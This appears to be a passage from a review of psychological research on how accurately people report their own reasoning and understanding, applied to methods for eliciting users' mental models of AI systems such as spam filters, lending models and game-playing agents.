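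People who had read the passage as part of the story knew no more about its effect than people who were guessing. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people give a reason, they usually do not consult a memory of their own thinking. They judge which causes would be plausible, using theories picked up from their culture or experience, or they may come up with a theory on the spot if they have none. The reason can be correct, but only because the theory happens to fit the case.

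Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea by having women read a job applicant's file. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw a file, guessed how such facts would influence them.

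| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants correctly reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades are supposed to count, but observers guessed these influences correctly too. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate report is evidence of access to one's own reasoning only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

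Johansson, Hall and colleagues found in 2005 that people sometimes invent reasons for choices they didn't make. They showed participants two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then gave them the chosen photo and asked them to explain the choice. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to swap in the other photo. Participants missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

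Critics objected to both the statistics and the questions in the 1977 experiments. Smith and Miller (1978) argued that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their reasons. Each correlation in the table compares only five averages, one for each fact, so the low values are very imprecise. Group averages also cannot show whether a particular woman knew what had influenced her.

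Smith and Miller's objection to the stocking experiment reappears in a review by Newell and Shanks, *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). Shoppers usually look from left to right and compare each item with the one before. If they switch to the new item whenever it seems no worse, they will end up with the last pair. They have then chosen by quality, as they said, and position affected only the order in which they looked. The interviewers would have had to ask about the comparisons to find out whether people knew how they had chosen. This is a good objection to the stocking experiment, but it does not explain why readers credited a passage that had no effect. (They may have been telling the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, a possibility that Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge.)

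Evidence also counts against the claim that people know no more than observers. Newell and Shanks cite three studies from the 1980s, one by White, in which people's own reports predicted their responses better than observers did. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged some limits of their evidence. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also did not interrupt anyone mid-thought, tell people to watch their own thinking, or coach them to do so.

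### Which reports to trust

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) gives an account of when people's reports should be accurate. People can attend to only a few things at once, perhaps four. While they are attending to something, or just afterwards, they can usually report it. Later they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, and they may fail or recall something similar from another time. If they never attended to it, they have nothing to remember and can only infer what happened.

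Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head, for instance, can report that they first worked out 7 times 45 and got 315, but not how they know that 3 plus 4 is 7, because that answer comes to mind without any steps. Practice makes more steps automatic, so experienced people can often report less than beginners. This fits the fact that Ines said nothing about learning when she thought aloud.

On this account, many participants in the 1977 experiments gave wrong answers because they were asked about things they had never attended to. Ericsson and Simon most trust what people say while thinking aloud and what they say about a particular episode immediately after it. They are wary of general questions at the end of a long session, such as "How did you do these tasks?", because people may answer from their ideas about how the tasks should be done. They are also wary of questions about what someone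 would have done in other circumstances, which the researchers asked readers of the shortened Updike scene. They prefer the approach of an older study of combat pilots, which asked each pilot to think of one occasion when he had felt disoriented and describe what he saw, heard or felt that brought it on.

The wording of a question also affects how strong the answer is as evidence. Suppose a participant has just solved a puzzle and the researcher asks, "Did you use X as a subgoal?" The participant could say yes without remembering anything. The evidence is better if the researcher asks whether there were any subgoals and the participant names X, and better still if the participant mentions X unprompted while recounting the solution. By this standard, Ines and Omar gave the weakest kind of evidence when they both said yes after being asked whether the filter learns from clicks.

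A 1931 experiment by Maier shows how the two accounts differ. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it as it came towards them. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that one instead. Nisbett and Wilson took this as evidence that even the correct reports were guesses.

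Ericsson and Simon point out that the people who forgot the hint all said the solution had come to them in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step remembered it. This fits the idea that people can report the steps they attended to. It doesn't explain why people credited the useless hint, although Ericsson and Simon could reply that people who remembered no steps had to infer a cause and chose the one that seemed more likely.

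A weakness of this account is that researchers seldom know independently what a person attended to, so they can blame almost any wrong report on inattention. The advice about timing has better support. In some learning experiments, researchers reward certain responses according to a rule that they don't reveal. When studies ended with a vague question such as "What did you think the experiment was about?", sometimes after further trials without rewards, people seemed to have learned the rule without being aware of it. Studies that asked people straight after the last learning trial what they had been thinking generally found no unconscious learning. Critics replied that these more specific questions could have given the rule away, so an interviewer has to ask questions specific enough to uncover what people know without supplying the answer.

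### Controlling a system without being able to explain it

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent studied people's knowledge of an external system, which makes their experiments more relevant to mental models. Participants controlled simple computer simulations, such as a sugar factory whose output they had to keep at a target level by choosing the number of workers, or a simulated person whom they had to keep friendly. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule for the factory:

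next output = 2 × workers − last output

Workers are counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, both on a scale from 1 to 12. On about two-thirds of turns, the computer also moves the output up or down by 1,000 tons. Ignoring that change, if the factory has just made 5,000 tons and the participant employs 800 workers, the next output is 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. If the participant keeps 800 workers, output drops back to 5,000 tons. Someone who expects the same number of workers to produce the same amount of sugar will find the factory baffling.

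*On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments in which practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them afterwards. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Instruction did improve control when participants also had to talk while they worked, but talking without instruction had no effect on either control or answers.

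People who controlled the systems better tended to give worse answers. Nine of the ten correlations between control and answers were negative. Only one was statistically significant on its own, but their average was also significant. Broadbent and his colleagues took such results as evidence of two kinds of learning. In one, people learn deliberately and can report what they learned, while in the other they passively pick up which events go together and can report little.

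A simpler explanation is that people who control the system well see less of it. The questions typically gave a level of output and a new number of workers, one of 144 possible combinations, and asked what would happen next. Someone who reaches the target quickly and stays there sees only a few of these combinations, far fewer than someone who struggles. Buchner and colleagues tested this explanation with 38 students. In the second block of 30 turns, students who spent more time on target had seen fewer different combinations (a correlation of −0.40), and students who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly (0.37). The correlation between time on target and correct answers was slightly negative but not significant.

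A second experiment, with 81 students, only partly supported this explanation. Students who had the same target throughout produced results similar to those of the first experiment. The others got a new target for each block, so they saw more combinations, about 40 compared with 31. Under this explanation they should have answered more questions correctly, but they averaged 8.2 out of 24, compared with 9.7 for those whose target stayed the same. Varied experience evidently isn't enough if people don't have time to make sense of it.

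The questions may also have missed what people knew. One good way to run the factory is to set the number of workers, in hundreds, about halfway between the last output and the target, both in thousands of tons. After an output of 5,000 tons, with a target of 9,000, this rule gives 700 workers, and the next output is 9,000. A participant could know and state this rule without knowing what 900 workers would produce after an output of 6,000 tons (12,000). A low score on the questionnaire would show that the participant lacked a general model of the factory, but not that they were unable to put their knowledge into words.

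Stanley, Mathews and colleagues (1989) used a form of teach-back in which participants chose what to say. People practised control tasks of this kind and gave instructions for someone else to follow, and the researchers tested how well newcomers did with those instructions. People's own control often improved suddenly, without a similar improvement in what they could tell others, and useful instructions came late in learning. A teach-back session after a user's first hour with a system may therefore miss much of what the user can already do. But experts' instructions did help newcomers, as did simple rules of thumb, so skilled people can put at least part of what they know into words.

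### Better tests of awareness

Experiments like these have led many psychologists to conclude that unconscious processes guide much of what people do. Newell and Shanks argue that the evidence is weak because the tests of awareness are often poor, and an insensitive test will make people look unaware of things they know. They want researchers to ask about the information people used, at the time or very soon afterwards, to provide the same cues that prompted the behaviour, and to make sure that people are not just giving a socially acceptable answer.

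Studies of expert judgement show how much people's apparent insight into their own reasoning can depend on the test. In a 1972 study, 13 stockbrokers assessed shares and rated how much weight they gave to each of eight kinds of information. Their ratings correlated at only 0.34 with the weights that researchers calculated from their decisions. Harries and colleagues (2000) instead tested whether family doctors could recognise their own weights. The doctors had decided whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, they looked at bar charts of the weights behind their own decisions and those of 11 other doctors, and picked the three charts closest to their own approach. Their own chart was among the three 48 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

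Two earlier studies by Reilly and Doherty used both kinds of test on the same people. Participants were remarkably good at recognising their own approach in a set, but the weights they stated matched their decisions only poorly to moderately. A researcher who used only the stated weights would have concluded that these people hardly knew how they made decisions. Still, weights calculated from people's decisions predicted their further decisions better than their stated weights did in almost every case, so their statements left something out.

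Asking sooner also helps people report their reasoning accurately. Lagnado and colleagues (2006) had participants make a series of predictions from several cues and rate after each prediction how much they had relied on each cue. The ratings agreed closely with the participants' actual use of the cues, and in a further experiment, giving the ratings did not affect the overall accuracy of the predictions.

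The most extensive recent evidence comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described in a table of nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards the participants rated how much each attribute had mattered and said which shortcuts they had used, such as deciding by a single attribute. The researchers fitted statistical models to the choices and compared the results with the reports.

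For homes, the average correlation between reported and calculated weights was 0.80, and it was 0.86 in a second study with a new set of choices for each person. For films it was 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. People were worse at describing their method as a whole. Between 35 and 47 per cent got it exactly right, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, the scientists were almost exactly right about the proportion of people who would describe their method correctly, but they expected a correlation of only 0.44 for the weights.

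The comparison with observers is a stricter test. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for accurately describing how that person had chosen. Observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, lower than those of the participants, who received no bonus. Nisbett and Wilson's theory gives no reason to expect participants to do so much better than well-informed observers, although Nisbett and Wilson would have expected participants to do well, since the attributes were in plain view and were obvious reasons to choose a home. Morris and colleagues could not rule out that participants relied partly on what they already knew about their own tastes. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films did not report their choices more accurately.

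People varied widely in how accurately they reported their own choices, and those who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than others. It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond tables of attributes. In a college thesis on food choice by Farber (2026), 471 people chose between foods described by nine attributes and then ranked the attributes. Only 12.9 per cent ranked first the attribute that had most influenced their choices, barely more than the 11.1 per cent expected from guessing. But each person made only 27 choices. Morris and colleagues had found from simulations that they needed a large number of choices to measure an individual's weights accurately, and they settled on 100. Some of Farber's participants may therefore have reported their top attribute correctly but been compared with a wrong estimate.

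### Reasons for a choice and beliefs about a system

Newell and Shanks distinguish knowing which cues predict an outcome from knowing which cues one uses oneself. A doctor might know that a symptom indicates a disease without realising how heavily they rely on it when diagnosing it. Newell and Shanks suspect that experts who rate the "importance" of cues sometimes confuse the two. Ines could make the same mistake if a researcher asked her how important the sender's address is. She might say how much she thinks the filter relies on it, or how much she relies on it herself when she looks for spam.

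Ines can report her beliefs about the filter without knowing where they came from or which of them made her click. The experiments on stockings, detergents and faces therefore do not show that she would misreport those beliefs. If anything, Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is encouraging for research on mental models. In their view, people who give reasons are stating their theories about what causes what, and a researcher who asks about a spam filter wants to learn such theories. The readers who overrated the effect of the crib passage described their beliefs about fiction quite well, even though they misjudged their own reactions.

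The worry that people make up theories on the spot does apply to studies of mental models. Someone who has never wondered how a filter works can still give a plausible answer, and may believe it, especially since people tend to overrate how well they understand such systems. The answer would then show what the person finds plausible when asked, which may differ from any belief that guided their earlier use of the filter. Ericsson and Simon's advice can help researchers tell the two apart. If Ines mentions the sender's address while describing a particular click, before anyone has brought it up, she probably had it in mind when she clicked. If she mentions it only in answer to "How does the filter work?", the researcher cannot tell whether she did.

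Berry and Broadbent's results apply most directly, because they asked participants about the system rather than about their own motives. A user may handle a system skilfully but explain it badly, and interviews alone would underrate that user's understanding. They would also overrate a user who can repeat an explanation, since hearing it may not have helped that user handle the system. But the simulations were small and followed fixed rules, and participants had only a short time to learn them. People who have used a product for years may have learned to explain what they know, like the experts whose instructions helped newcomers.

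Researchers can learn little about mental models from people's high accuracy about their own choices, as in the study of homes and films. A person can know exactly how much a kitchen mattered to them without knowing how the rental website ranks its listings. The finding is more useful for studying why users follow or reject an AI system's recommendations, provided users can see the relevant information as clearly as the participants could see the attributes.

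Researchers should be especially careful about asking users how their understanding has changed. In a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, high-school students gave their opinions on busing children to racially integrate schools. A week or two later they discussed the subject in small groups, each including a student whom the researchers had primed with arguments against the group's view. Most of the students who had supported busing changed sides. When the researchers asked them to recall their original opinions, and warned that they would check, these students remembered having been against busing all along. None of the participants said that the discussion had changed their mind. A user who has just read an explanation of a spam filter may likewise think they already knew what it said. To measure the explanation's effect, a researcher therefore has to ask what the filter does both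 before and after the user reads the explanation.

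## Experiments on overrated understanding and on the effects of being asked

Asking people how well they understand a system is quicker than having them explain it, so evaluations of explainable AI often rely on users' ratings of their own understanding. Psychologists have found that such ratings usually fall once people try to explain what they rated. This is a reason to distrust the ratings, and it also complicates any comparison of elicitation methods, because a question that changes how people judge their understanding may change the understanding too.

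### Rating, explaining and rating again

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they know in more detail than they do how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
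2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, saying how each step led to the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

The second ratings were lower, and they fell more for devices and other causal mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that there was no illusion for procedures. General overconfidence would have affected every kind of knowledge, so Rozenblit and Keil concluded that something about mechanisms misleads people. Warning participants that they would be tested made the drop smaller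 but did not remove it, according to a passage from their paper quoted in the Skeptophilia blog post *The illusion of understanding* (2015).

One proposed cause of overrated understanding is that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it does it. Another is that they can name the visible parts and forget the hidden ones. People may also feel that they know whatever they could easily look up, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that this feeling will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get. All three could apply to Ines, who knows which button to click, has a word for what happens next ("train"), and could ask a chatbot about the rest.

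A common criticism is that people misread the first rating question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker, and who wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. If Ines likewise thinks the rating question is about using the filter, she can honestly rate her understanding at 6. When she has to write an explanation, she realizes that the researcher meant the mechanism and lowers her rating to 3. She has learned what the question meant, and may never have had an illusion about her knowledge.

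*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested this objection and another one, that people might give lower ratings the second time whatever they did in between. In three experiments, participants rated six things, explained one of them and rated all six again. From the second experiment on, the instructions defined "understanding" as being able to state how each step causes the next, and a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table shows how far average ratings fell on the seven-point scale.

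| Experiment | Thing the person explained | Things the person did not explain | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: six devices | 0.39 | 0.54 | none |
| 2: the same devices, clearer instructions | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3: devices, natural events and economic policy | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Ratings still dropped with clearer instructions, but first ratings of the same six devices averaged about 3.5 with them and 4.0 without. The participants were different people, so this is only weak evidence that misreading accounts for part of the illusion. Simply rating twice accounts for another part, about half of the drop in the second experiment.

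In the middle column, participants who had explained a zipper also lowered their ratings for snow and earthquakes. This is harder to reconcile with the usual account, in which people try to explain a zipper, notice the gaps in what they know about zippers and lower their rating. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, found the same among 69 students who explained six of twelve household devices. Their ratings fell further for the six devices they had not explained than for the six they had, but they always rated the unexplained ones last, after struggling through six explanations. Trying to explain something seems to make people more modest in general, at least about mechanisms.

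### Users of explainable AI

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in people using an AI system. Participants played private lenders on a made-up lending website. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with an AI model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Coloured cells showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. For one borrower, having three or more dependants had lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points from the average of 32 per cent.

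Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online on their own. After exploring the explanations, they explained in writing how the model made its predictions, answered eight questions about what it would predict in new cases, and saw how many they got right. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage.

| Rating given after | With a moderator | Online |
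|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants in the online study answered an average of only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, against 1.86 expected from guessing, even though their second rating, given before the questions, had made the explanations look successful. Participants with a moderator averaged 2.85. Chromik and colleagues did not test anyone's predictions before showing the explanations, so we can't tell from the scores whether the explanations helped.

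Writing an explanation significantly lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding only when a moderator was present. Those participants spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with 7 online, and may also have felt less comfortable claiming to understand the model while someone watched. Online, ratings barely changed until participants saw their scores. The final drop therefore had little to do with self-examination, because people who learn that they got five or six of eight questions wrong have been told that they don't understand the model. This result is discouraging for researchers who use guided reflection, since it suggests that people who write a quick explanation on their own may remain as confident as before.

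### Rated and tested knowledge of AI

More recent studies have compared people's ratings of their own AI knowledge with their scores on a test. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, surveyed 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." They also answered multiple-choice questions set in classroom situations, including one about which task called for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied.

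The ratings covered four areas and the test three, giving twelve correlations, which ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Random error cannot explain such low correlations. Correcting for unreliability would raise the highest to only about 0.35, even if it came from the least reliable part of each measure (reliability of 0.75 for the ratings and 0.63 for the test). The pattern is also poor, because teachers' ratings of their ability to evaluate AI correlated less with the part of the test on evaluating AI (0.10) than with the part on concepts (0.17).

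Zhang and colleagues sorted the teachers by profile into six groups. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but scored below average, while another group of 59 gave themselves low ratings and scored near the average. A low correlation between self-ratings and scores therefore does not mean that everyone overrates themselves, and a researcher cannot correct self-ratings by subtracting the same amount from each.

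*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies of German-speaking adults, in which self-ratings correlated with test scores at 0.21, 0.04 and 0.05. The pooled correlation was 0.055, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. In one of the three, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), scores on a 51-question test correlated at 0.58 with another test of AI knowledge but at only 0.04 with self-ratings, so the test was measuring something, but not the same thing as the self-ratings.

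The pooled figure is less reliable than one would expect from a combined sample of 2,765. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire. The largest has 77 per cent of the weight, and its reported p-value is inconsistent with its reported correlation and sample size. Without it, the estimate rises to 0.107 and the interval becomes too wide to be useful. The classroom evidence is weaker still. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.39 between students' self-ratings and their scores on five questions, but the p-value of about 0.21 implies a sample of only about a dozen.

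These studies concern AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence of what to expect when someone rates their understanding of a particular spam filter. They also aren't evidence against asking people to describe a system. A researcher can learn from Ines's rating of 6 how confident she is, but needs her description, "it goes by the address", to learn what she believes and check it against the filter. Verí reasonably points out that self-ratings are still the right measure when a researcher wants to know how confident people are.

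### How being asked changes people's thinking

Reactivity depends on what researchers ask people to say. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies of people who reported their thoughts during a task. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) summarises the results as showing that performance did not change when people simply voiced their thoughts, but improved when researchers also asked for something extra, such as explanations of those thoughts. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts this difference.

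The first finding has exceptions. In one experiment, older adults who thought aloud while solving visual puzzles from an intelligence test gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on average, although nobody had asked them to explain anything. Younger adults gained nothing, and thinking aloud did not affect performance on the other tasks, which included mental multiplication. The researchers could not say why. Anyone studying older users should probably not assume that thinking aloud has no effect on them.

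Even asking people to rate their confidence can affect the results. In an experiment by Double and Birney, people who rated their confidence after each puzzle did better if they were already confident in their reasoning and worse if they were not. In another of their experiments, people who gave such ratings later judged their overall performance less accurately. Other studies, including one that used general-knowledge questions, found no effect. Researchers who collect a confidence rating with each prediction should at least check whether predictions change without the ratings.

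Explaining something to oneself often improves learning, which psychologists call the self-explanation effect. Meyers and colleagues cite studies in which people who explained material learned more than people who, for example, read it twice. They also describe an experiment by Williams and Lombrozo (2010) in which participants learned to sort items into categories. Those who explained why an item might belong to its category were more likely to discover the subtle rule behind the categories than those who carefully described the item. (The effect isn't universal. Prompts to self-explain have made no difference in some studies and have harmed learning in others.)

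Explaining thus leads people to look for a rule, which is a problem when a researcher wants to know whether they already had one. Suppose an interviewer asks Ines why the filter caught the supplier's invoice. She has always thought about addresses, but now remembers that the invoice had "FINAL NOTICE" in capitals and decides that the wording must matter too. Her new model is better, but it is not the one she had when she clicked "Not spam". Thinking aloud would probably not have changed her model, but it would also have told the researcher much less. The prompts that elicit the most information are also the most likely to change what the participant thinks.

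### Two methods in one session

Before the session, Ines has a model of the filter, M₁. Explaining the filter in the interview changes her model somewhat, and by the end she has a different one, M₂, which she then draws as a diagram. The researcher compares the interview with the diagram and attributes any mismatch to the methods. But the diagram shows M₂, while the interview may contain some of M₁ and some of M₂, so the two methods did not measure the same model.

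Low agreement between two methods can therefore result from a change in participants' understanding. Suppose an interview and a later diagram task both measure understanding perfectly on a 10-point scale, and three participants score 2, 4 and 6 in the interview. If each participant also learns enough from the interview to gain 2 points, the diagrams score 4, 6 and 8, and the correlation between the methods is still 1. If only the weakest participant learns from it, and gains 4 points, the diagrams score 6, 4 and 6, and the correlation is 0. Learning can lower the correlation when people learn different amounts, which is likely when some of them have more to learn.

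Carry-over can produce high agreement between methods. Omar may never have wondered what the filter does with his clicks until the interviewer asks. He then comes up with the list of approved addresses, and ten minutes later he draws it in his diagram. The two methods agree because the interview led him to form the belief that he later drew. The same person can also change their mind about one part of the system and carry over an answer about another, so the final correlation does not show how much of either occurred. This applies to any study that uses several methods with the same people, as Evans and colleagues' did.

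Researchers can counterbalance the order, with half the participants starting with the interview and half with the diagram, and test whether the order made a difference. But counterbalancing spreads the effect over both methods without removing it, and the effects may not cancel out if an interview changes people's diagrams more than drawing changes their interviews. It also needs many participants. Three methods have six orders and four have 24, so with the 12 participants that Hoffman and colleagues suggest, a study of three methods would have two people per order. Researchers can use fewer orders and still put each method in each position equally often, but they then learn less about which method affected which.

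Another solution is to give each method to a separate group, so that answering with one method can't affect anyone's answers with another. The researcher can then compare the groups' average results, but can't test convergent validity, which depends on whether the people who did well in interviews would also have drawn good diagrams. Separate groups are more useful for checking whether one method changes the results of the next. One group does the interview and then the diagram, while another does only the diagram. If the two sets of diagrams differ, the interview probably changed them. This check needs far more people than most interview studies have. Each group needs about 64 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

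A delay between methods gives people time to forget their first answers, but Wilson's second experiment suggests that a week is too short. When 133 students came back after 7 to 10 days, their ratings of the devices they had explained had risen only slightly and were still well below the original ones. They gave similarly low ratings to devices that were new to the second session, so switching to a different topic would not have helped either. These were ratings of understanding, and explanations or diagrams may not recover at the same rate. Researchers also lose data to a delay. Ten of the original 143 students did not complete both sessions, and 22 of those who did had looked up at least one of the devices in the meantime. Users of an AI system would go on using it between sessions, and a spam filter would also go on learning.

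Explaining a system can help people judge their own understanding, but this doesn't seem to account for the whole fall in their ratings. Wilson found that students lowered their ratings more when their explanations contained fewer causal links and seemed less complete to them, so the correction depended partly on how well they had explained. Wilson and Marsh had earlier found much the same in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*. But the quality of the explanations did not predict how far ratings fell for the other devices, and ratings fell a little even among people who had only copied out a paragraph. A general fall makes overconfident people's ratings more accurate, but it makes ratings less accurate for people who already underrate themselves, as the 59 teachers did.

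Better self-judgement also does little to help a designer prevent mistakes, because most users have never had to explain the system. An interview may rid one user of a false belief, but the designer still has to plan for users who hold it and haven't been interviewed.

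## Studies of users explaining an AI system they have just used

In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman and colleagues cite four studies as "compelling evidence of the value of task reflection". All four come from a research group at Oregon State University, which had people watch AI agents play strategy games and explain what the agents did. The studies show that people without training in AI can write a good deal about an agent's reasoning when researchers prompt them. Only one of the four compared people who got the full set of prompts with those who got fewer. That study measured how many of the agent's errors participants found, but not whether they reported their own beliefs accurately.

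### Predicting a tank's next move

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, worked with 124 people, none of whom was majoring in computer science or had taken a course in AI. They watched an agent that controlled a tank in the middle of a map. At every turn the agent had to attack an object in one of the map's four quarters. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if its own side suffered damage. The agent had learned to play by reinforcement learning, which means that over 30,000 practice games it gradually improved its estimates of how many points each move would bring. (Hoffman and colleagues describe the game in all these studies as a contest between two software agents. That fits the group's later studies, but here there was only one agent.)

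The game stopped at 14 decision points, where participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote a few sentences about why. They then saw what the agent did. A control group saw nothing else. A second group also saw heat maps of the parts of the game that had most affected the agent's estimates, a third saw bars showing how many points of each kind the agent expected, and a fourth saw both. After the last decision, everyone responded to a broader request: "Please describe the steps in the agent's approach or method."

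The researchers scored these final descriptions against four principles the designers wanted the agent to follow: act consistently, maximise its score, attack enemies rather than friends, and prefer large, healthy targets. Each principle was worth 25 points, with small bonuses for subtler observations and small deductions for misconceptions. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the descriptions and reached 90 per cent agreement, then one researcher coded the rest. People who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the control group, by about 23 points judging by the reported statistics.

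The study was designed to compare explanations, and it can't show whether the prompts helped. The control group had to predict and give reasons at every decision just like everyone else. The groups that saw explanations also had to say which heat map or bar was most important, and why, so their better descriptions may owe something to the extra questions. Hoffman and colleagues conclude from the four studies that reflecting on a task enhances learners' understanding. But Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. (Some decisions were much harder to predict than others, which could have hidden an improvement.)

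The 2023 version of Hoffman and colleagues' guide is also somewhat circular in citing this study to support reflection. Anderson and colleagues chose their methods on the advice of the 2018 version, and took from it the view that researchers can infer mental models from evidence of this kind. Their study assumes that people's accounts reveal their mental models, so it can't also be evidence that they do.

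### After-Action Review for AI

The US Army devised after-action review in the mid-1970s as a way of debriefing soldiers after training. A leader takes the group through what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to do better next time. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, introduced a version for people who are judging an AI agent, and Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, expanded on it. Soldiers review their own performance as a team, whereas in the AI version one person reviews the decisions of a system. It has seven steps:

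1. A facilitator explains the game and how the review will work.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The participant says what should happen in the next few rounds.
4. The participant watches those rounds and says what happened.
5. The participant says why it happened, notes anything good, bad or interesting on an index card, and sees the agent's own explanation.
6. The participant says what they would change about the agent's decisions, and whether they would let it make such decisions for them.
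7. After going through steps 3 to 6 for each part of the game, the participant fills in a questionnaire about the whole session.

The game was a version of StarCraft II in which two AI players fight along two lanes. Each round, they buy buildings that produce three kinds of troops, each strong against one of the others. The troops march towards the enemy's bases. The agent under review chose its purchases by working out a tree of possible moves and countermoves two rounds ahead, and its explanation was a diagram of part of this tree.

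Dodge and colleagues report two studies. In the first, 11 students went through the review one at a time, thinking aloud, and discussed every third round of the game. In the second, 22 students worked in small groups and wrote down their answers at seven decision points. Some saw the tree, and others saw only the agent's estimate of how good each immediate move was. Both studies used guided reporting, but neither tested its effect, because no participants explained the agent without the review.

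Participants in the first study generally liked the process. Many said it kept their thinking organised or logical, and only one said it didn't help. Dodge and colleagues sorted the participants' answers by Bloom's taxonomy, a scale teachers use to classify learning, from recalling facts (level 1) to creating new points of view (level 6). All 11 students reached level 5, evaluation, at least once, and all but one reached level 6.

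Rich answers can still be wrong. Several students seemed sure that the agent had a long-term plan, and one felt "certain" that it was trying to destroy a particular enemy base. The agent looked only two rounds ahead, so the diagram couldn't have shown such a plan. These students may have faithfully reported a false belief, or they may have come up with a purpose because they had to explain the agent's actions round after round and the question seemed to require one.

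The wording of the questions also influenced the answers in other ways. When asked what should happen, most students talked about what could happen. When asked why something had happened, they gave reasons, and when asked what they would change, they explained how to play better. Dodge and colleagues see this variety of perspectives as a strength. It is useful for judging an agent, but it also means that the choice of questions partly determines what a researcher finds in a user's mental model. The question in step 3, "What do you think should happen in the next round(s)?", is also ambiguous. A student could answer with the move they expected from the agent or the move they would make themselves, and only the first is a belief about the agent.

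The second study shows how hard it can be to tell where an answer came from. The researchers kept only the 50 of 132 written answers that clearly drew on the agent's explanation. The others could have come from watching the game, or from what the students already knew about similar games. An answer to "Why did it do that?" can be long and sensible and still reveal little about how the person thinks the agent works.

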